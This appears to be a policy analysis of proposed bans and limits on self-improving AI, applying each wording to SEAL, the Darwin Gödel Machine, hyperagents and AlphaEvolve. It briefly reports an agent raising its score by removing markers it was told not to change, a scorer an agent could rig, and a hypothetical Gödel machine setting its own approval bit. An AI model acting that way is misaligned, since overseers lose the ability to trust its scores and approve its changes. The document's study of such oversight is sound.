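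The most interesting change was to a faulty scoring program, which crashed on every test case if a solution failed one. The final agent patched it so that one failure no longer ruined the whole evaluation. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible and probably also improved the agent's own score. But an agent that can repair the program that scores it may also be able to rig it, and nobody could tell from a higher score alone which it had done.

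Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. Given what agent 114 did, that part would also need to collect its own evidence. For example, the sandbox could record every tool that runs, so that an agent could not affect the check by rewriting its own log.

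## What the proposed bans on self-improving AI say

Research groups that make part of their system unmodifiable do so voluntarily. Some scientists, campaigners and politicians want a rule, binding on everyone, that AI must not improve itself, or must not do so without a person's consent. None of their proposals was law at the start of December 2026. The proposals differ enough in wording that a system could comply with one and break another.

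### The Beijing red line

The best-known wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists agreed on in Beijing that March, rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

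Because of the words "able to", a system could cross this line without ever improving itself. But "able" could refer to either skill or opportunity. A language model may know how to fine-tune a model like itself but have no access to the server that holds its own weights. If the signatories meant skill, developers would have to remove the knowledge or not build the model, whereas a good sandbox might be enough if they meant opportunity. The mention of approval fits opportunity better, since a person's approval can give a system access but not skill.

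Either way, someone has to show that a system lacks a particular ability. IDAIS makes developers responsible for this and suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Tests are better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out, because a system can fail a test for other reasons. The first hyperagent, for example, scored 0% in paper review because of a formatting error. A proof would need the kind of formal description that has held up work on the Gödel machine.

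The signatories included the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so their proposal also covers a system that builds a better successor without changing itself. The new system is compared with the one that created it, not with an absolute threshold. A weak model that makes an equally weak one is therefore covered, while a very strong model that makes a clearly weaker one may not be, even though its product could be much more dangerous. The signatories also set no minimum for "improve", so a change that makes an agent 1% faster counts as much as one that doubles its skill.

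The signatories require both explicit approval and assistance from people, so failing to object wouldn't count as approval. Read strictly, the rule forbids fully automatic self-improvement even if the system's owner has agreed to it in writing, because approval alone isn't enough. It is less clear whether a research group that approves a run, writes the tests and pays for the computers has given the kind of assistance the signatories had in mind. They also don't specify whether a person must approve the whole run or each change.

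The signatories call for methods to "operationalize" the line before there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross it. They want governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and national regulators to adopt matching rules. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels the statement "enacted" because the group adopted it, but no government has to follow it.

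Another red line rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross the others. A system that hid its ability to improve itself would cross this line even if it never used that ability.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, a larger group of scientists and public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on enforceable limits on AI by the end of 2026. One example they gave is a ban on AI systems replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation.

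This is close to the Beijing wording but more permissive in two ways. It doesn't require people to assist, so a fully automatic experiment could comply if somebody authorised it. And because people usually give authorisation in advance, the requirement reads more naturally as approval of the run than of each change.

The other difference is the word "significant", which excuses trivial changes but comes without a measure. Small changes also add up. If a system makes a hundred changes and each speeds it up by 0.5%, the total is

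$$1.005^{100} \approx 1.65$$

or a gain of about 65%. A regulator who judged each change separately might never find a significant one. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare the system with the last version that a person authorised.

There was no sign of the agreement at the start of December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. The US government openly opposes one. In September, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his speech to the General Assembly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The next day, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who works on relations with China, was still asking for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards."

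### ControlAI's "No AIs Improving AIs"

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, goes further than either statement. Its policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators with the power to prohibit certain capabilities. Under the heading "No AIs Improving AIs", the brief would prohibit AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The group's longer 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, includes the same prohibition.

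The clause has no exception for human approval. The omission seems deliberate, because ControlAI mentions permission elsewhere in the brief. It wants to prohibit "unauthorised" replication, which implies that a person could authorise some copying, and it would let the regulator forbid access to outside networks "even with authorisation" if the access is unsafe by design. An engineer who reviewed and accepted every change an AI proposed could still break the rule, since the AI would have done the improving.

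Taken literally, though, the clause covers only "other" AI systems, so it doesn't apply to a system that changes itself. ControlAI addresses that case in a separate list of the regulator's tasks, which includes prohibiting "autonomous self-improvement". The word "autonomous" might allow self-improvement in which a person takes part. So the brief seems stricter about an AI that improves a different AI than about one that improves itself, which ControlAI probably didn't intend.

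The rule doesn't clearly exempt ordinary software either. The phrase "not directly written by humans" describes neural networks, whose weights come from training, and not spreadsheets or chess programs, which people write line by line. But "particularly" only marks the trained systems as the worst case and doesn't exempt the others. It is also unclear whether "those" refers to the systems that do the improving or the ones they improve. If a hand-written program that tries a hundred learning rates and keeps the best is an AI system, it breaks the rule every time it helps to train a network. A court would need a definition of "AI system" to decide, and the brief doesn't provide one.

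The size of the improvement doesn't matter for the prohibition, and neither does the size of the model. ControlAI proposes licences for training runs above $10^{25}$ operations and for data centres that can perform $10^{17}$ operations a second. That speed takes only about a hundred H100 chips, and a data centre exactly at the limit would need more than three years for a training run of the licensed size:

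$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{17}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.2\ \text{years}$$

But the prohibited capabilities would remain prohibited even below these thresholds. Application licences are more flexible. A developer who builds on a licensed model would get automatic approval if the new application adds no significant capability. ControlAI did not use this test for AIs that improve AIs, though it could have.

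Although the rule's limits are uncertain, a regulator could punish a violation severely, by withdrawing licences, deleting the AI system and prosecuting the developer.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The only proposal in the form of a bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Its central ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained those abilities. It would therefore prohibit a company from building a superintelligence entirely by hand, but might allow a weak system that repeatedly rewrites itself.

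The sponsors narrowed the definition in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that equalled people at 30 out of 100 kinds of work could arguably have met the earlier definition but wouldn't meet the later one. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, whatever else they can do.

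The summary of 3 September also included systems that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This would have mattered a lot for self-modifying agents, because a frozen model might need only better agent code to reach that level. The phrase does not appear in the later release or in the account of the bill's text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

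A second part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which Stan reports the sponsors define as systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights would then reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{25}$$

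The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The approval would have to come from the government, so a researcher's sign-off on an experiment in her own laboratory wouldn't be enough.

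The one-page summary of 3 September has no clause on self-improvement. By 23 September the sponsors were presenting it as a main target, but accounts of how the bill treats it conflict. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan, who cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign. Both could be true if the department looked for the ability and then had the company remove it. But if it is only a warning sign, a company could keep a self-modifying system as long as it accepted closer supervision.

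Casar's own descriptions suggest a ban but differ on what it covers. In the release, he said the bill would "immediately halt" the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". On a call with reporters the same day, he said it targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. An agent that edits its own tools modifies its functions without developing new AI, while a model that designs a different model for a customer develops new AI without improving itself. If an engineer approves each step, the process has human input and so wouldn't be recursive self-improvement by Common Dreams' explanation, although the system would still be modifying its functions.

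People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. Casar was still campaigning for it on 30 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

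Some people who want stricter AI rules also oppose the bill or decline to endorse it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he objects to the 3 September version because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

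### Company thresholds and a speed limit

AI companies' own rules on self-improvement don't forbid it, but they require the company to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two such levels. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

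Anthropic's 2025 policy was similar. Its first threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. For such a model, the policy required stronger security for the weights and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A higher threshold covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

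These definitions measure the effect on research, which the proposed bans mostly don't do. An agent could repeatedly rewrite its own code without reaching a threshold if the result didn't speed up the company's work. On the other hand, the company writes the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results, and can change the policy. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling" of its models if safety fell behind. It doesn't mention that Anthropic had since weakened that promise. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote the policy. That change is a stronger argument for a law than the quotation is. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and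 follow it, but they still choose their own thresholds.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something between a threshold and a ban: an outline for a law with a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If every generation had to wait that long, there could be at most about four to six a year, though the wait wouldn't limit how much each improves on the last. It would give people time to test a model before the company uses it to build the next one, and other parts of the outline would let the government block a model that independent testers found unsafe.

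Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build the technology first. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Casar answered that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

### The case for a rule, and the main objection

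Supporters of a rule worry that people will lose the ability to check the systems they build. Test results for one version of a system may no longer apply once the system replaces that version. In Shao and colleagues' tests, for example, a coding model almost stopped refusing to write malicious code after it had trained on its own problems. If each version also helps to build the next one faster, people have less time to notice such changes. IDAIS expects the risk of losing control to grow as machines approach human intelligence. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, at research institutes in Beijing, argue for setting red lines before the danger arrives, both for advanced AI and for those responsible for it. A rule that requires approval keeps someone in a position to refuse. The concern about outdated tests is a good reason to retest a system after it changes, but a weaker reason to ban the mere ability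 to change, since an unused ability doesn't make earlier tests out of date.

The main objection is that the rules describe AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, existing systems have the traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors said in their release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They could reply that this is why they want a ban now. That reply works for a system that does AI research, but not for an office assistant that only saves notes for later tasks. A narrower rule would need a threshold for how much improvement is too much. The Global Call's only threshold is the word "significant". The companies have set more precise thresholds, but they judge for themselves whether their systems cross them.

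| Proposal and status | What it forbids or limits | Does human approval excuse it? | Does the size of the improvement matter? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS (statement, 2024) | The ability to copy or improve itself, or to create systems of similar or greater ability | Only if a person also assists | No | National regulators, checked by an international audit |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (statement, 2025) | Self-replication or significant self-improvement | Yes, if explicit | Yes, but without a measure | Governments, under an agreement they haven't reached |
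| ControlAI (policy proposal) | AI that improves or develops other AI, and autonomous self-improvement | No exception for AI that improves other AI | No | An independent national regulator |
| Sanders and Casar (bill, 2026) | Superintelligence, and possibly the ability to modify its own functions | Not for superintelligence; other advanced AI needs government approval | The level reached matters for superintelligence; no minimum reported for self-modification | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
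| Amodei (outline for a law, 2026) | Use of a powerful new model to develop its successor during a waiting period | Not during the wait | No minimum reported | The government, with independent testers |
| OpenAI (company policy, 2025 version) | Further development at the Critical level without adequate safeguards | No, only safeguards do | Yes, for example research at five times the 2024 speed | OpenAI |

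## Whether today's systems would be banned

The Gödel machine, SEAL, the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents all change themselves to improve. The table lists the facts about each that matter most for a ban.

| System | What changes | Who proposes a change | Who accepts it | Is the result more able? | Does it outlast the experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any part of its program | Its proof searcher | The same program, after a proof | Yes, by its own utility, if it finds a proof | Nobody has built one |
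| SEAL | A model's weights | The model | A fixed rule based on test results | Yes, on questions about passages and on selected puzzles | The test copies don't, but the trained model does |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent code | OpenAI's o1 suggests it and the parent agent writes it | A fixed rule: the new agent must run and be able to edit code | Yes, on coding tasks | Yes, as code that also works with other models |
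| Hyperagents | Agent code, including the part that makes changes | The modifying agent | Fixed tests and, in the main experiments, a fixed way of choosing parents | Yes, on coding, paper review, robotics and math grading | Yes, and it helped with a job the agents hadn't seen |

In the three existing systems, people started the experiments, chose the tests and read the results, but a program accepted each change made in between.

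None of the proposals requires an improvement to be permanent, so SEAL's developers couldn't defend it by pointing out that the program deletes most of the updated copies. A lasting result could still make a violation more serious, because other people can use it. For example, Zhang and colleagues planned to publish the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and its whole archive of changes, except for anything that gives an agent broad access to a computer.

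### The verdict under each wording

The next table applies each proposal to SEAL, the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, and compares approval of the run with approval of each change.

| Proposal | If approval of the run is enough | If each change needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS: no ability to self-improve without approval and assistance | No clear violation | All three violate it |
| Global Call: no significant self-improvement without authorisation | No violation | All three violate it, unless SEAL's improvement is too small |
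| ControlAI: no AI that improves AI | All three violate it | All three violate it |
| Sanders and Casar: no superintelligence | No violation | No violation |
| Sanders and Casar: possible ban on self-modification | Two violate it, and SEAL may | The same |
| Amodei: a wait before a powerful new model helps build its successor | No violation | No violation |

IDAIS requires both human approval and human assistance. The researchers approved their own experiments and gave the systems a good deal of help. SEAL learned from questions that crowd workers had written, and the Darwin Gödel Machine generated its proposals using a prompt that people had refined. Hyperagents had the least help, because its first modifying agent had no instructions on what makes a good change. All three comply if supplying the tests and the computers counts as assistance.

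If each change needs explicit human approval, none of these systems meets the requirement. Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents' code and scores, and *Hyperagents* reports human oversight throughout its experiments, but watching a change happen is not the same as explicitly approving it.

If "able" in the IDAIS wording means having the skill, the rule might also cover a model that has never changed itself. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* trains a model in a skill that "recursive self-improvement ultimately requires", so a regulator could object to that model even if it had no access to its own weights.

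The Global Call's wording gives similar results but is more open to argument about how large a gain must be. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on its coding tasks looks significant. SEAL's gain is also large, but a regulator might discount it because the model could have answered the questions more easily if it had been given the text in its prompt.

ControlAI's rule has no exception for approval, so it covers all three systems under either reading. The Darwin Gödel Machine's child is a separate program that runs alongside its parent, and SEAL trains a copy of its model. If the child or copy counts as another system, an AI has developed another AI, which the rule prohibits. A developer might argue that the rule applies only to "other" AI systems and that these systems improve themselves, but then ControlAI's separate prohibition of autonomous self-improvement would cover them, at least when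 nobody takes part in the individual changes.

Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence would not cover SEAL, the Darwin Gödel Machine or hyperagents, since none of them comes close to exceeding people in most domains. If the bill also bans systems that can modify their own functions, the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents would violate it, because their developers built them to do that. Whether SEAL would violate it is less clear, since SEAL supplies data to a training program that it can't alter. Amodei's waiting period would affect none of the three, because SEAL uses small models and the other two don't change their models' weights.

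A Gödel machine would comply with the Global Call if a person only had to approve the run, but not if a person had to approve each change. Its programmers could try to require approval of each change by adding a huge penalty to the utility function for any rewrite that a person hasn't accepted. The machine would normally keep this penalty, because it uses its current utility function to evaluate any new one. But it would detect a person's acceptance only through some bit in its memory, and it might find a proof that it would gain more utility by setting the bit itself than by waiting for the person.

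### If approving the run is enough

Researchers could easily accept this reading, because somebody always starts an experiment deliberately. This makes the rule weak, but it would still forbid an office agent from finding unused computing power and fine-tuning a copy of its own model without being asked. That would be a fairly good example of the loss of control that the IDAIS statement warns about.

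None of the approval-based wordings limits how many changes a single approval can cover. In Cheong and colleagues' version of SEAL, the model wrote 750 self-edits in each of four rounds, so one decision to run the experiment led to 3,000 self-edits. A faster system that made one change a minute would make more than 500,000 in a year, and the person who started it might have left the company by then.

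Approval also means little if the approver can't foresee the changes. Zhang and colleagues approved the run in which agent 114 raised its score by removing markers that they had told the agents not to change. If the rule requires only approval of the run, this change would count as approved, though it would be odd to say that they had approved it.

*Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". If that happens, a person who approved a run may be unable to tell whether it still matches what she approved.

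One answer is a more specific permit, which could state how many changes a system may make, which parts it may edit, how much it may spend and when it must stop. It could also require tests that the system isn't optimising for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly recommends that engineers who use automated program search track additional measures that the search isn't optimising and make the test environment as robust as possible.

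These conditions would make approval of the run much more useful. Someone would still have to decide what a reasonable limit is, and a cap of 80 changes doesn't limit the size of each change. If the researchers also write their own permits, the rule depends on their caution.

### If each change needs approval

Requiring approval of each change gives a person a real chance to refuse, and for a small experiment it needn't cost much. A programmer who spent half an hour reviewing each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 changes would need 40 hours. At $100 an hour, her time would cost $4,000, less than a fifth of what the run cost. The run would take longer because it would have to wait for her at night and on weekends.

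The number of approvals SEAL would need depends on what the law counts as a change. Over two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues had the model write 500 lists of implications and used each one to update a copy of the model. A law that counted every update would require at least 500 approvals. But the original model changed only once per round, when it trained on the best lists, so a law that counted only those changes would require two.

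The problem is worse for ordinary training, because a large run adjusts the weights in many thousands of small steps. Nobody could approve each step, and trying to do so would teach them nothing. It would be more sensible to require approval for each version of the system that people start to use or that helps to produce the next version. The two rounds of SEAL would then need two approvals, and the Darwin Gödel Machine would need one each time it added an agent that could become a parent.

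Even with a better unit, a broad rule could catch routine engineering. Engineers often have a program try many training settings and keep the best. Zweiger and colleagues compared 200 combinations of settings before their knowledge test, and in the puzzle test a language model chose the settings. The two procedures did much the same job, though the second sounds more like self-improvement. A rule that covers both would require somebody to approve changes that simple search programs have made for years.

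Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates, raises the same difficulty. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* describes a line of research in which models train on their own solutions, after a checking program or the model itself has selected the good ones. Each solution, like a self-edit in SEAL, is training data that the model wrote for itself. A company that trains on a million such solutions can review the selection rule and a sample of the solutions, but not every solution.

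*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a case between tuning and self-improvement. Its agents post-train a model with 30 billion weights, meaning they train it further after its main training. Each trial takes several weeks, so waiting a day for a person's approval would hardly slow the system down. Deciding what that person should review is harder. In later rounds, the system reached record scores on its internal measure, mostly by improving one weak kind of reasoning, but the gains didn't carry over to the external target. A reviewer who saw only the internal scores would probably have approved the change.

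### A threshold, a floor or an exemption

Lawmakers could avoid much of this overreach by regulating only significant improvements, but they would have to specify the baseline. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved a great deal on its deliberately basic first agent but only caught up with the human-built OpenHands, so it would show no improvement if the baseline were the best existing tool.

Comparing a system with existing tools would suit a rule about new dangers, since a weak agent that catches up with ordinary software adds few of them. But such a rule would also let a system improve unchecked until it overtook everything else. By then it might be changing quickly, and its developers would have had little practice in reviewing it.

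A capability floor would instead exempt all systems below a certain level. Training computation is one way to set it. By the rule of thumb of six operations for each weight and token, a model with seven billion weights, such as the one in SEAL's knowledge test, would reach the proposed threshold of $10^{25}$ operations only after about 240 trillion tokens:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{14}$$

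That is far more text than developers use for a model of this size, so SEAL would be exempt. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify because it doesn't train its model. If the floor counts only the computation used to make a change, no change to agent code would reach it, however capable the agent became. If it also counts the computation used to train the frozen model, even a trivial edit to the code around a large model would need approval, and perhaps so would a note that an office assistant saves for later.

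A developer could also get around a floor by letting an agent evolve around an exempt model, then installing the finished code around a much stronger one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent kept its advantage when Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer Claude model. The transfer would count under the law as a single change made by a person, even if the code were the result of 80 unreviewed changes. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a new test whenever agent code moves to a model above the floor.

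Exempting particular methods from a ban looks simpler. *A-Evolve-Training* distinguishes classical automated tuning, which adjusts numbers, from systems that rewrite code. Exempting classical tuning would allow most routine work and SEAL's puzzle test, but it would also allow changes to settings that can do real damage, as Cheong and colleagues' trouble with a high learning rate suggests.

An exemption for synthetic data would be riskier. It would cover Absolute-Zero, whose small coding model almost entirely stopped refusing to write malicious code after training on harmless-looking problems it had generated itself. This is a strong reason to require models to pass tests after training instead of regulating how their training data is produced.

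A research exemption would cover all three published systems. It would also cover a company's most powerful unreleased model, since the company could truthfully call its work research. Limiting the exemption to isolated experiments would narrow this loophole, as long as the exemption ended when the code or weights left the sandbox.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind that searches for better programs. Google's Gemini language models write changes to a piece of code, a program scores the results, and a database keeps good and varied versions for later rounds. According to the company's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent made AI training more efficient, "including training the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself".

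Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain how in a white paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*. Training a language model involves multiplying very large matrices. A small program, called a kernel, divides each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule by timing candidates on Google's AI chips. The researchers used half of a set of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half to check the result.

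The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures differ so much because the kernel does only part of the work. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the overall speed-up:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of total time that one part takes, and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. With $s = 1.23$, an overall saving of 1% means the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

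This may not make any AI more capable. The rule changes how quickly the chips multiply but not the multiplication itself, so the same training run should produce much the same model, a little sooner. Gemini gets better only if Google spends the saved time on something useful, such as more training. The models that found the rule had already finished training, so only later versions could benefit, although Novikov and colleagues write that Gemini "optimizes its own training process".

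People were so heavily involved in AlphaEvolve's work that it would satisfy even the IDAIS requirement for human assistance. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer first supplies instructions, starting code and a program that scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months working out which goals and constraints would guide it to valid solutions.

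AlphaEvolve could also comply with a rule requiring approval for each change. Most of its candidates never become part of Gemini's training, so a person would only have to approve the one that does. Human experts at Google confirmed that an optimised version of another kernel was correct for all possible inputs, and chip designers there verified a change to a circuit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an agent that nobody has reviewed may write the next one.

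AlphaEvolve can also evolve the prompts it sends to its models, which changes part of its own agent code. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse at discovering matrix multiplication methods without this feature. A strict rule would require a person to approve those prompts too.

Under the Global Call's wording, a 1% saving is probably not significant, and Google authorised it anyway. ControlAI's clause is much stricter and doesn't exempt small improvements. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, generally available on Google Cloud according to a July 2026 update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) states that the payment company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. ControlAI's clause would forbid this because one AI improved another.

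The clause would also forbid some safety work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small trained programs that monitor what happens inside a language model. The search closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible performance. A regulator could exempt safety tools, but a search method that improves a safety probe may be just as good at improving something else.

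Novikov and colleagues call these gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loop takes months, so the results don't amount to rapid self-improvement. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days might not slow the loop much. The researchers suggest, as a natural next step, training new Gemini models to perform as well on their own as the old ones do with AlphaEvolve's help. That would change the weights of a leading model and bring AlphaEvolve much closer to SEAL's method, at a far larger scale.

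Most of the figures come from Google. The white paper says AlphaEvolve reduced engineering work on the kernel from several months to days, while the announcement says from weeks to days. The 2026 report describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its AI chips, but doesn't update the figure for Gemini's training time.

### AI-led research inside the companies

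Anthropic and OpenAI use their models for much more than speeding up one kernel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The Decoder's headline gave the figure as over 90%.

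Claude's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the research, because an engineer may choose the experiment and describe the program she wants, and Claude may then write every line. Some of the code may also have nothing to do with training the next model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If people review each piece of code before it is merged, the company comes closer to having humans approve each change than any of the three research systems. But a bottleneck also creates pressure to review less carefully or to let another model do the reviewing.

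A later figure comes closer to measuring research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision. The share was measured in August and was up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they could overestimate another model's part in a project. Without an outside check, nobody can say by how much.

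OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the research priorities. The claim is the company's own assessment, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

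Outside reviewers have had trouble checking such claims. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report says about AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the risk. A staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. These criticisms of the evidence don't show that the risk was high.

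Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what the shares could mean for speed. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work in no time at all, and the rest took as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

Doubling the pace in this way would require AI to eliminate half of the time research takes, and reaching the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold would require it to eliminate 80%. The real effect could be smaller because the work Claude leads still takes time and supervision, or larger if Claude also speeds up the other 74%.

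Public measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress so far. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. From April 2024 to the end of 2025, it rose about 15 points a year. But new models usually reflect research done months earlier, so an acceleration that began in summer 2026 might not show up yet.

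In one respect, this work is closer than the published research systems to what the proposals are meant to prevent. Claude helps build the next Claude, which is likely to be more capable and which Anthropic will release to customers, while none of the published research systems produced a new leading model. The IDAIS wording expressly covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

The companies seem to be further from violating a rule that requires human approval. They say people still choose the direction, supervise the research and review the code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic places itself in a scenario where efficiency keeps growing but people keep control of the direction, one step short of full recursive self-improvement. An approval rule would probably allow this work but, if it required approval of each change, forbid the far weaker research systems, which makes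 it a poor match for the danger. ControlAI's rule would forbid both, and Amodei's waiting period would apply only to the companies.

Controlling the direction of research is also closer to approving the run than to approving each change. If Claude led most of a project and a manager approved only its goal and its final report, Anthropic could still say that people were directing the research. To check compliance with a stricter rule, a regulator would need records of who accepted each change and how long they spent on it, which a percentage of work led by AI doesn't provide.
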